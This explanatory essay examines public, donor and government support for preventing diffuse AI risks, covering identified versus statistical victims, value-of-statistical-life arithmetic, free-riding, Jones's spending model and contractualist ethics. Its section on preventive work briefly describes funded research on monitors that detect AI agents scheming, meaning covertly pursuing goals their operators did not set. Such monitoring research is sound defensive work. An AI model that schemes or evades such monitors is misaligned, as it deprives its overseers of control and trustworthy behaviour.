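# Support for preventing diffuse AI risks: what the public, donors and governments back, and why

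## Identified victims, statistical victims and preventive work on AI

Preventive work on artificial intelligence (AI) is research, testing, standard-setting and oversight meant to stop a harm before it happens. Much of it deals with diffuse risks, which are spread over a large population where nobody can say beforehand who would be hurt. Governments, companies and philanthropists pay for this work, and people disagree about whether they pay enough. The debate usually starts from the claim that people do more for a victim they can name than for a greater number they cannot. That claim may or may not hold for AI, and two recent cases illustrate the comparison between identified and statistical victims.

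Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco. They allege that three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, and that the company alerted neither them nor the authorities after their son raised the subject of suicide, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI has contested a similar suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. The public knows something of who Mathias was, because KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that he was the youngest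 of five siblings, had taken up painting and was the peacemaker among his friends.

The second case is a grant to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million from a large philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution's staff think that AI far more capable than humans might arrive within a few years, and they want stronger grounds for confidence that such a system would be safe. If they succeed, everyone's risk will fall a little, but no one will be able to say that the grant saved their life. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the award as the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and adds that most of its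 grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from a single calendar year. The award is a counterexample to the assumption that money follows only named victims.

### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted identified and statistical victims in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs a costly operation to live until Christmas, and predicted that strangers would send many small donations to save her. Then he imagined a report that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts would decay and slightly more patients would die of preventable causes. He thought few people would cry or donate in response. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quote this passage in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* and add the real case of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas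 in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations. They say that similar resources spent on preventive health care for children could save hundreds of lives, but give no calculation for the number.

An identified victim is a particular person whom others know to have been harmed or to be in danger. A statistical victim is someone who, statistically, will be harmed but whom nobody can name in advance. A victim can be identified while the cause of the harm is still disputed, as in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The same person can also move from one category to the other. In 2025 Mathias Habib was one of a great many teenagers using ChatGPT, and a death among them was a matter of probability.

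*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces Schelling's essay to a practical problem. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a think tank, to design a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts searched for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage on a fixed budget. They gave the lives of the aircrews a weight of zero because they saw no way to quantify them, and their calculations favoured swarms of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys, that would suffer heavy losses. This infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of whom were former pilots. RAND's economists spent years trying to work out what weight to use instead. Schelling proposed asking how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, rather than what a life is worth.

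The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a programme cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 10 million people. The expected number of deaths it prevents each year is the population multiplied by the cut in risk:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

If each of those people would pay $50 a year (an invented figure) for the cut, together they would pay $500 million, or $5 million for each life it is expected to save. Economists call the $5 million the value of a statistical life. Banzhaf reports that the economist Trudy Ann Cameron wants to retire the term because the public thinks it means a price on lives, when economists mean a price on risks.

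Nobody can ever identify the 100 people whose lives the programme saves. If 8,000 of the 10 million would have died of the cause in question without the programme, and 7,900 die with it, each survivor has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being someone the programme saved, and no survivor can find out. A single year's death toll is also weak evidence that the programme worked. If the deaths are independent, chance alone typically moves a yearly toll of 8,000 by about 90 in either direction (the square root of 8,000), so a fall of 100 from one year to the next could easily be luck. Many years of records might show that the programme worked, but they still would not identify anyone it saved.

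### Who will be harmed, and whether anyone will be

In that example, some of the 10 million will certainly die, and the only uncertainty is which ones. With many of the AI risks that worry researchers, it is also uncertain whether anyone will be harmed at all. People often treat these two kinds of uncertainty as the same.

If the 10 million people faced a single event instead of small, separate risks, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing them all at once, each person's risk would be the same. A programme that removed the event would also still save 100 expected lives a year. But while removing the separate risks prevents between 80 and 120 deaths in nearly every year, removing the single event prevents none in 99,999 years out of 100,000 and 10 million in the remaining one. The victims of the single event are known in advance, because it would kill the whole population.

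A risk to all of humanity is of this second kind. If an AI system caused human extinction, the victims would be everyone alive at the time, and the only uncertainty is whether it will happen. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, again only for illustration, the expected toll among about 8 billion people would be 80,000 deaths a year, but the actual toll in almost every year would be zero.

| | Harm is almost certain unless someone acts | Perhaps no one will be harmed |
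|---|---|---|
| **The victims are known** | A child trapped in a well | A catastrophe that would kill everyone alive |
| **The victims are not known** | Next year's road deaths | An AI-assisted attack with a pathogen that would kill part of the population |

Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) divide statistical lives along the same line in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*. Lives are predictable when someone can forecast fairly accurately how many will be lost, and unpredictable when the losses depend on a rare, large event. They argue that societies usually take more care over predictable lives when the same number is at stake. One reason is that low probabilities are hard to estimate, according to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt was a researcher. Their argument is about how institutions tend to behave,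 and it concerns a different distinction from Schelling's. His girl and his hospital patients differ mainly in whether anyone can name them, and in both cases people will die. An experiment that compares a named child with a statistic about sick children therefore reveals little about how people treat a disaster that may never happen.

Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that identified and statistical victims form two separate classes. Identified victims tend to be more vivid and more certain to die, and they make up a larger share of the group at risk. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 of the millions who fly, but once a plane has crashed and killed everyone aboard, they are 120 out of 120. On this view, victims lie on a continuum from a small risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. Human extinction fits at the first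 end if it is described by each person's risk today and at the second if it is described by its death toll. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that the choice of group is often a matter of framing, since one can define a group of any size around almost any hazard. They see no good reason, for instance, to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible.

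### What preventive work on AI consists of

Some preventive work is basic research. Governments, companies and philanthropists jointly support the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The projects are in fields from computer science to cognitive science.

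Other work consists of tests and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant is funding Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to build monitors for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The monitors look for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an agent's operators did not set. They are "black box" tools, which rely on an agent's visible behaviour without access to its internal workings.

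A third kind of project strengthens whatever depends on AI systems rather than changing the systems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI-related disruption.

Nobody can identify a person whom any of these programmes saved. A monitor that catches an agent scheming may have averted a disaster, or an incident that would have caused no harm. The 100-lives example also assumed a known reduction in risk, but nobody can say that a given alignment project lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or by any other figure. Resolution's own staff acknowledge that they may end up with evidence of why alignment is hard.

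Preventive work can also begin with an identified victim. LBCI reports that the Habibs want damages and want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott are suing the company over the overdose that killed her son, Sam Nelson, at 19. OpenAI replied, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, that it continues to strengthen how ChatGPT responds in sensitive and acute situations. Such safeguards would mostly protect people whom nobody can name, so spending prompted by an identified victim does not always divert money from statistical victims.

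### Four meanings of "support"

People who claim that the public does or doesn't support preventive work on AI may mean any of four things. The first is concern, measured by whether people tell a pollster they are worried. Saying so takes no effort, and a person can worry about many things at once. The second is ranking, which is harder because people have to place AI risk above or below other problems, such as crime or housing prices. The third is willingness to pay, the amount of money a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. The fourth is what donors and governments deliver, either money that reaches a recipient or a law in force.

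Evidence for one kind of support is not evidence for another, and even careful researchers move between them. Jenni and Loewenstein introduce the identifiable victim effect in terms of money, writing that society will spend far more to save identified people than statistical ones. In their first study, though, the participants who rated risks scored them from one to five by how much attention each deserved relative to the other risks for which government is responsible. Those ratings are evidence of how participants rank risks, but they don't show what anyone would pay.

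Announced funding can also be mistaken for funding that has been delivered. In October 2026 the UK government announced a package of about £600 million against AI threats, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report. The sums listed for biosecurity, cyber protection and the UK AI Security Institute come to £415 million. Much of the rest, such as £18 million for a chip design academy, has little to do with preventing harm. The whole package was still a plan when it was announced, just as $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on conditions that Resolution has yet to meet.

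Funding can also come without public concern. Coefficient Giving alone decided on Resolution's grant, which took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The grant is strong evidence of what Coefficient Giving wants, but almost no evidence of what voters want. Conversely, a poll that found widespread alarm about AI would be weak evidence of what funders want.

There are three competing views about support for preventive work on AI. The first is that it gets too little, because people respond to victims they can name and because everyone benefits from a prevented disaster whether or not they helped pay for it. The second is that harms with identifiable victims rightly come first, because those people are being hurt now and the larger disasters may never happen. The third is that the public already backs prevention, and the shortfall comes from politicians and institutions failing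 to act on that support.

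## The case that preventive work gets too little support

People who think preventive work gets too little support argue that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people, so the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is large even if the probability is low. They argue that research, testing and oversight can lower that probability, but that funders spend less on this work than it is worth because they bear its whole cost and receive only a small share of the benefit, which is spread across everyone.

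Several economists hold this view. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, concludes that "we are very likely underinvesting", even if nobody cares about future generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write of an "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety research. They ask how large a chance of human extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts a 45% chance of immediate extinction if extra consumption always adds a worthwhile amount, but only 0.28% if its value falls off somewhat faster, which they consider more realistic. (Their text prints the lower figure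 as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.)

A planner that cautious would pay a great deal to remove the risk. The theory of public goods explains why real funders, who don't plan for humanity as a whole, might pay much less.

### Free-riding, with numbers

One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can stop people who didn't pay from using it. The economist Paul Samuelson, who formalised the idea in the 1950s, gave an outdoor circus and national defence as examples in a passage reprinted in KEI's *Social Goods*. A lower risk of human extinction fits the definition very well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred in an early article that such reductions "may therefore be undersupplied by the market", a line quoted in the LessWrong discussion *x risks are a tragedies of the commons*. A commons is a slightly different problem because, unlike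 safety, a shared resource such as a stock of fish can be used up.

Suppose an AI disaster has an expected loss of 1,000, and a research programme costing 100 would cut that loss by a fifth. The programme is worth 200, twice its cost. If the loss is spread equally over 100 funders, each gains 2 from the programme. Any funder who paid for it alone would be 98 worse off, so none of them funds it alone.

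Suppose 100 funders benefit equally from a prevention programme that can be any size, and each unit of money spent prevents 2 units of loss in total. If every funder paid 1, each would come out ahead by 1. But a funder who withholds its 1 gives up only 0.02 of its own protection, because the other 99 funders would have received the rest of the benefit.

| Net gain to one funder | The other 99 each pay 1 | The other 99 pay nothing |
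|---|---|---|
| **It pays 1** | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| **It pays nothing** | 1.98 | 0 |

The funder is better off by 0.98 if it pays nothing, whatever the others do. All 100 funders face the same choice, so the programme goes unfunded and each ends up worse off than if everyone had paid. This is free-riding, and it can happen even when every funder understands the risk.

### The Samuelson condition

The example settles whether the programme is worth funding, but not how large it should be. Suppose a second 100 of spending would prevent a further loss of 120, and a third would prevent only 70. The funders as a group should buy the second and stop before the third. In general, they should keep spending until the benefits of the last unit, added up over everyone who receives them, equal its cost:

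MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Under what economists call the Samuelson condition, a group should fund a public good until the cost of one more unit equals the combined benefit of that unit to everyone in the group. Someone buying a private good such as bread compares the price with their own benefit alone. If a funder of safety research does the same, and receives a hundredth of the total benefit, they stop paying once an extra dollar prevents less than $100 of loss. The group should keep paying until an extra dollar prevents only $1 of loss.

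Marginal benefits are also hard to measure. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's observation that if people's answers determine how much they pay, "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" and claim to want the good less than they do.

A donor who cared only about her own safety would give almost nothing, since she is one of about 8 billion beneficiaries. An altruistic donor also counts the benefits to other people, and if she is rich enough she can pay for the whole programme. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution fits this description. But altruists can also free-ride, because a foundation that wants the research done may be just as happy if another foundation pays for it.

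Companies have to cover their costs, but Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures and cannot capture all of the benefit. Competition makes this worse. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each reasons that the others will carry on if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are. Companies still have private reasons to pay for some safety work. For example, a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files makes the product easier to sell. Such a monitor is a poor fit for the strict definition of a public good, which the textbook chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls "highly restrictive". If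 companies underfund safety because others share the benefit, the shortfall should be largest in work that no customer would pay for.

The United States has roughly 4% of the world's population. If benefits follow population, a US government that counted only its own citizens would fund a programme only if its worldwide benefits were at least about 25 times its cost, but it would fund such a programme even if no other country contributed. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. They also point out that whether one funder is enough depends on the kind of work. A breakthrough in verifying that an AI system is safe needs only one successful funder, because everyone can then use the result. But a rich funder cannot prevent unsafe development everywhere by spending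 more at home, because the country with the weakest controls can endanger the rest.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones tries to put a number on the optimum. He imagines a typical person who divides income y between consumption c and prevention x, and who faces a single risk of extinction some years later. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

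Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best choice, the satisfaction lost by spending one more dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones rearranges this into a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

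The share of income to spend on prevention is the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a low value for effectiveness and 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

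The full model needs a description of how risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, N is the number of people who pay, and α governs how quickly spending works. Jones sets α from the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on prevention. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and there are ten years in which to act. In slides from August 2025, Jones puts this more simply, saying that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

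| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| There are 20 years in which to act | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2% and a share of that risk, between 0 and 100%, that spending could remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The zeros come from runs where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. In the model, the best amount falls steeply, from 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove a fifth of the baseline risk to zero if it can remove a tenth.

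These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. A 1% risk to a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it every year for ten years comes to about $134,000, which is more than the expected loss. That spending would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a gain worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over the ten-year period, which makes prevention look ten times cheaper than it is. When both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline prevents only about 40 cents of expected loss, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction reduces the short formula's 1.8% to about 0.18%, or some $56 billion a year for the United States. That is still far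 more than the grants described so far, but it depends on the guess of 0.01 for effectiveness.

Jones's conclusion can still hold after the correction if the inputs are less conservative. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If a 5% risk fell within the next decade, the first dollar spent on prevention would prevent about $2.10 of loss. At the baseline risk, it would prevent about $1.30 if one future generation is counted. In the August slides, Jones settled on spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, which is less than his simulations produced.

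The model assumes everyone pays the same share, so it estimates how much a government should raise in taxes, not how much individuals would give voluntarily. Jones also weighs only American lives against American money. If large spending is justified on those terms, the United States would gain even by paying alone, so free-riding between countries can't explain why it doesn't spend that much. The explanation would have to be domestic, such as the incentives of elected politicians.

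### Scope insensitivity and numbing

Some psychologists suspect that most people, unlike the free-rider in the worked example, don't know what the programme is worth, because the size of a loss barely registers with them. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a benefit at nearly the same amount whether it reaches a few people or many. The psychologist Paul Slovic's related idea of psychic numbing is that each additional victim adds less to people's concern than the one before. If, for illustration, concern grew with the square root of the death toll, a disaster that killed a million people would arouse only 100 times as much concern as one that killed 100, though it killed 10,000 times as many. Slovic has also suggested that concern may even fall as the toll rises.

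Numbness to the scale of a risk would make underfunding worse. Under the Samuelson condition, the efficient level of a public good depends on the sum of what people would pay for it, so if they ignore scale, the total is too low even when everyone answers honestly.

Free-riding and numbness to the size of the loss predict different responses to taxes. In the worked example, a free-rider would vote for a tax that took 1 from every funder, because the programme would return 2. Someone numb to the size of the loss might vote against it because they never felt that the programme was worth 1. Both explanations predict low donations, so support for compulsory funding is better evidence about which is right. Experiments that compare named victims with statistics test a related idea.

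For extinction risk, numbing seems the weaker of the two explanations. It concerns people's feelings for others, but Jones's typical person is trying to stay alive. Someone who ignores a 1% chance of their own death is more likely to doubt the estimate than to be overwhelmed by the number of other victims. Extinction would also kill everyone in the group at risk, which should increase concern on Jenni and Loewenstein's account.

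### Whether more money buys less risk

The worked example assumes that the programme cuts the expected loss by a fifth. If the programme had a 50% chance of working and otherwise did nothing, it would be worth the 100 it costs. At any lower chance, the funders who refuse to pay would be right. There is no measured figure for AI, so Jones's simulations draw values between 0 and 99% for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

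Some safety research could add to the risk. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. Research on how models work internally, for example, could improve oversight but also help developers build riskier applications. If a programme cut an expected loss from 1,000 to 800 but also sped up development enough to raise it by a quarter, the loss would be back at 1,000. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", or presenting advances in capability as safety work. A government that doubled its safety budget might then pay for research that companies would have done anyway.

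Even useful work has diminishing returns. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on information security, and often should spend far less, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the result to controls on AI agents. If the result also applied to extinction risk, an expected loss of $100,000 per person would justify spending at most about $37,000 per person, or a little over 4% of GDP a year for ten years. But Gordon and Loeb considered a single organisation protecting itself against losses it can estimate, and their result sets only a maximum, so it can't show that spending is too low.

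In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) disputes the claim that high risk makes prevention more valuable. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, those who got through this century could expect only about four more. At 1% a century, they could expect about 99. So the higher the continuing risk, the shorter the future that acting now can be expected to save. The objection is serious for people who base their case on distant generations. It is much weaker against Jones's baseline, which counts only people alive today, and it also weakens if the danger is concentrated in a short period and then passes.

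People who want more funding can reply that, at current levels of spending, even a very small reduction in risk would justify the cost. With Jones's figures of a 1% risk and $10 million per life, the expected loss is about $34 trillion, counting only the 340 million or so people in the United States. Resolution's $160 million grant would pay for itself if it removed about 1 part in 210,000 of that risk. Jones's baseline curve implies that the grant would remove only about 1 part in 560,000, which isn't enough. But he drew the curve to describe spending in the trillions, and if funders pick the best projects first, the first few hundred million dollars should remove more risk than the curve implies.

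Some preventive work is also more closely tied to capability research than other work. Blomquist and colleagues think funders can separate monitoring tools, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and some kinds of testing from capability research. Technical alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. A cautious funder could start with the work that is easier to separate, but much of the hope for controlling systems more capable than people rests on alignment and supervision research.

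Almost any project can clear a bar as low as 1 part in 210,000 on somebody's estimate, and no experiment could distinguish a grant that cleared it from one that achieved nothing. Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise using expected values to make decisions under this much uncertainty, and also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a threat will themselves cause harm. Funders can get firmer evidence on narrower questions, such as how often a monitor catches an agent that testers have instructed to misbehave, but they would still have to guess how much that catch rate changes the probability of a catastrophe.

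## The case for putting identifiable harms first

One reason to put harms to identifiable people first is that the results are easier to check. A rescue team soon learns whether it has brought a trapped miner out alive, but a funder may never learn whether a grant reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe. A moral reason is that a person facing certain death may have a claim to help that no number of people facing tiny risks can outweigh. A political reason is that warnings about catastrophe may suit the AI companies and draw attention away from people already suffering harm. Any of these reasons could hold even if the catastrophic risk is real and large.

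### Judging claims before and after the outcome

In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, an interdisciplinary essay collection, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) describe how the preference for identified people leads societies to put treatment ahead of prevention. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Jenni and Loewenstein cite MacLean, who thought that rescuing identified people often makes no sense even as a way of reducing risk, and Gibbard, who thought it immoral not to act when one could save an identifiable person. Jenni and Loewenstein themselves doubt that familiarity is a good basis for policy, because it would let media coverage decide who gets help. By that standard, learning that Mathias Habib had taken up painting is no reason to favour him over a teenager whom no newspaper has profiled.

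Contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a stronger defence. It holds that an act is right if we can justify it to each affected person individually, so we compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them together. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) illustrates the appeal of this view with an example. A bystander can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but stopping it will make the passengers late. It seems clear that the bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are, even though enough small delays might add up to more harm than one death.

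Suppose a rescue fund can free one trapped person, who will otherwise certainly die, or protect 1,000 people who each face a separate 0.2% chance of death. It can't afford both. Protecting the 1,000 would save two lives on average:

1,000 × 0.002 = 2

The ex ante view compares the claims by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The trapped person stands to lose a whole life, while each of the 1,000 stands to lose a 0.2% chance of one, so each of their claims is only 1/500 as strong. Since nobody may add the claims together on this view, the fund should free the trapped person. The philosopher Johann Frick argues in the same way for rescuing Jones, a trapped miner, even if the money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out Frick's argument in order to criticise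 it.

The ex post view compares people as they will be once the outcome is known. If the fund frees the trapped person, some of the 1,000 will probably die, and each of them will lose as much as the trapped person would have. The strongest complaints on the two sides are then equal, and Scanlon allows the number of people harmed to break ties. Two deaths are worse than one, so the fund should protect the 1,000.

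Rüger thinks this last step is hasty, because two deaths is only an average. If the risks are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least two of the 1,000 die, a 27% chance that exactly one does and a 14% chance that nobody does. An ex post theorist who gave weight to those odds might still free the trapped person.

### Why anyone would judge claims in advance

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view uses an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of being unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. If a doctor had only one child to treat and cared only about that child, the riskier vaccine would be the better choice. Rüger calculates that if full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the riskier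 vaccine has an expected value of 9.99. Frick reasons that what is right for each child separately is right for all million of them.

The philosopher Caspar Hare, in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, defends the same principle, that one should do what is "expectedly best for everybody". He argues that many dealings with individuals can make up a dealing with a group. The vaccine case is a problem for the ex post view, which seems to require leaving a million children with a paralysed leg, because the riskier vaccine will kill about 1,000 children and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

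The principle only settles cases where one option is best for everyone, though, and the interests of a trapped person and 1,000 others conflict. To decide between them, Frick needs the further premise that the strongest individual claim wins. That premise would favor rescuing Jones even if the safety measures would benefit 1,000 miners rather than 100, and about 20 would die without them. Frick concedes that at some number of expected deaths his view "goes too far". He would then bring in another moral principle that counts people's overall wellbeing.

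Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives a more extreme example. A lottery will pick 800 of New York's 8 million residents to die, and one can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Before the draw, each New Yorker faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. Francis thinks this is clearly wrong. He also objects to Frick's extra principle, which would have to let 800 deaths outweigh one death without letting any number of headaches outweigh a death. He argues that a principle that could do this would make comparing individual claims largely redundant.

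Rüger finds a stranger result in a case where a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive but be permanently disfigured, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 when the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore lets one person die to spare 25 people a much smaller injury, only because nobody can see who that person is.

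Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. A newer defence of identified victims, Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025), does not appeal to prospects, and treats a name as important only as a sign that the victim exists. Zameska imagines having to choose between two acts with the same risk of killing someone: firing a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualism requires justification to actual people and the box may be empty.

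Zameska limits the argument to cases where the expected losses are equal, and acknowledges that the same reasoning seems to recommend destroying the box even if it might hold 100 people. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject contractualism.

Zameska's argument also provides only limited support for putting identifiable victims ahead of preventing AI catastrophe. Most of the people whom human extinction would kill are already alive. Like the person facing the revolver, they certainly exist, and only the outcome is in doubt. People who might be born in the next century are more like the possible occupant of the box. The argument could therefore put a named victim ahead of future generations, but it gives no reason to favor that victim over living people who share a risk.

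### When the risk strikes everyone at once

Now suppose the 1,000 people face a single event with a 0.2% chance of killing them all, instead of separate risks.

| If the fund does not help them | One trapped person | 1,000 people, separate risks | 1,000 people, one shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each person's chance of death | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | 86% | 0.2% |
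| Chance that two or more die | 0% | 59% | 0.2% |

The ex ante view still favours the trapped person, since each individual's chance of death is the same as before. The ex post view may now favour the trapped person too, because if the fund carries out the rescue, there is now a 99.8% chance that nobody else will die.

Curran argues for putting identifiable harms first with the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes, and his donation would halve it. On average the research saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, and the donation lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 2 million. Arthur can therefore treat the patients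 and be almost certain that no one will die because he didn't fund the research. Funding the research would mean letting ten people die without being able to tell them that it will probably save anyone.

Some philosophers allow moderately strong claims to add up, so that saving ten people from quadriplegia could outweigh saving one from death. Curran argues that the claims of the 100 million still don't outweigh a patient's, using a test based on Alex Voorhoeve's work. Under this test, a person's claim counts against a stranger's life only if that person could permissibly let the stranger die rather than bear the loss. Someone who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road ought to cross, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Similarly, nobody could permissibly refuse to run a 1 in 2 million risk to save one of Arthur's patients, so no number of such risks can outweigh a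 patient's life.

Francis rejects that conclusion. In his example, 100 Texans face certain death while 8 million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance of all being killed together. Protecting New York would save 800 lives on average, but the most common ex ante and ex post views both imply saving the Texans. Francis would protect New York. He argues that each of those views has faults serious enough to justify abandoning it, and that any view without those faults must let small risks of death count against certain death.

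The result also changes if people choose before anyone is trapped. Suppose 1,001 people all face the shared 0.2% risk, and one of them will later be trapped, but nobody knows who. A promise to fund the rescue cuts each person's chance of death by about 0.1 percentage points, while removing the shared risk cuts it by 0.2, so everyone would do better to choose prevention. Francis credits the philosopher Michael Otsuka with the point that a government might justify such a policy to each citizen even without adding up their claims. But once someone is trapped, keeping to the policy would mean leaving a known person to die. Frick's method judges people's prospects at the moment of choice, and by then that person's prospects are far worse than everyone else's.

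How much this argument restrains AI funders depends on the size of the programme. For Resolution's $160 million grant to pay for itself on Jones's figures, it had to reduce a 1% risk by about 1 part in 210,000. That would lower each American's chance of death by about 1 in 21 million, far too little to pass the test of the choking child. But a programme that halved the risk would lower each person's chance of death by 1 in 200, and many people would think it permissible to refuse to take a 1 in 200 risk of death to save a stranger. Such a programme would consist of about 100,000 grants like Resolution's, each removing the same amount of risk. Every grant could fail the test even though the programme as a whole passed, so a funder would first have to decide whether to judge the grant or the programme.

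Curran also addresses the argument to people who want to help others, particularly in the very far future, and sets aside reasons of self-interest. A taxpayer who wants AI research for her own protection isn't choosing to neglect a patient the way Arthur is. That matters for public funding because the people who would pay for it are also at risk.

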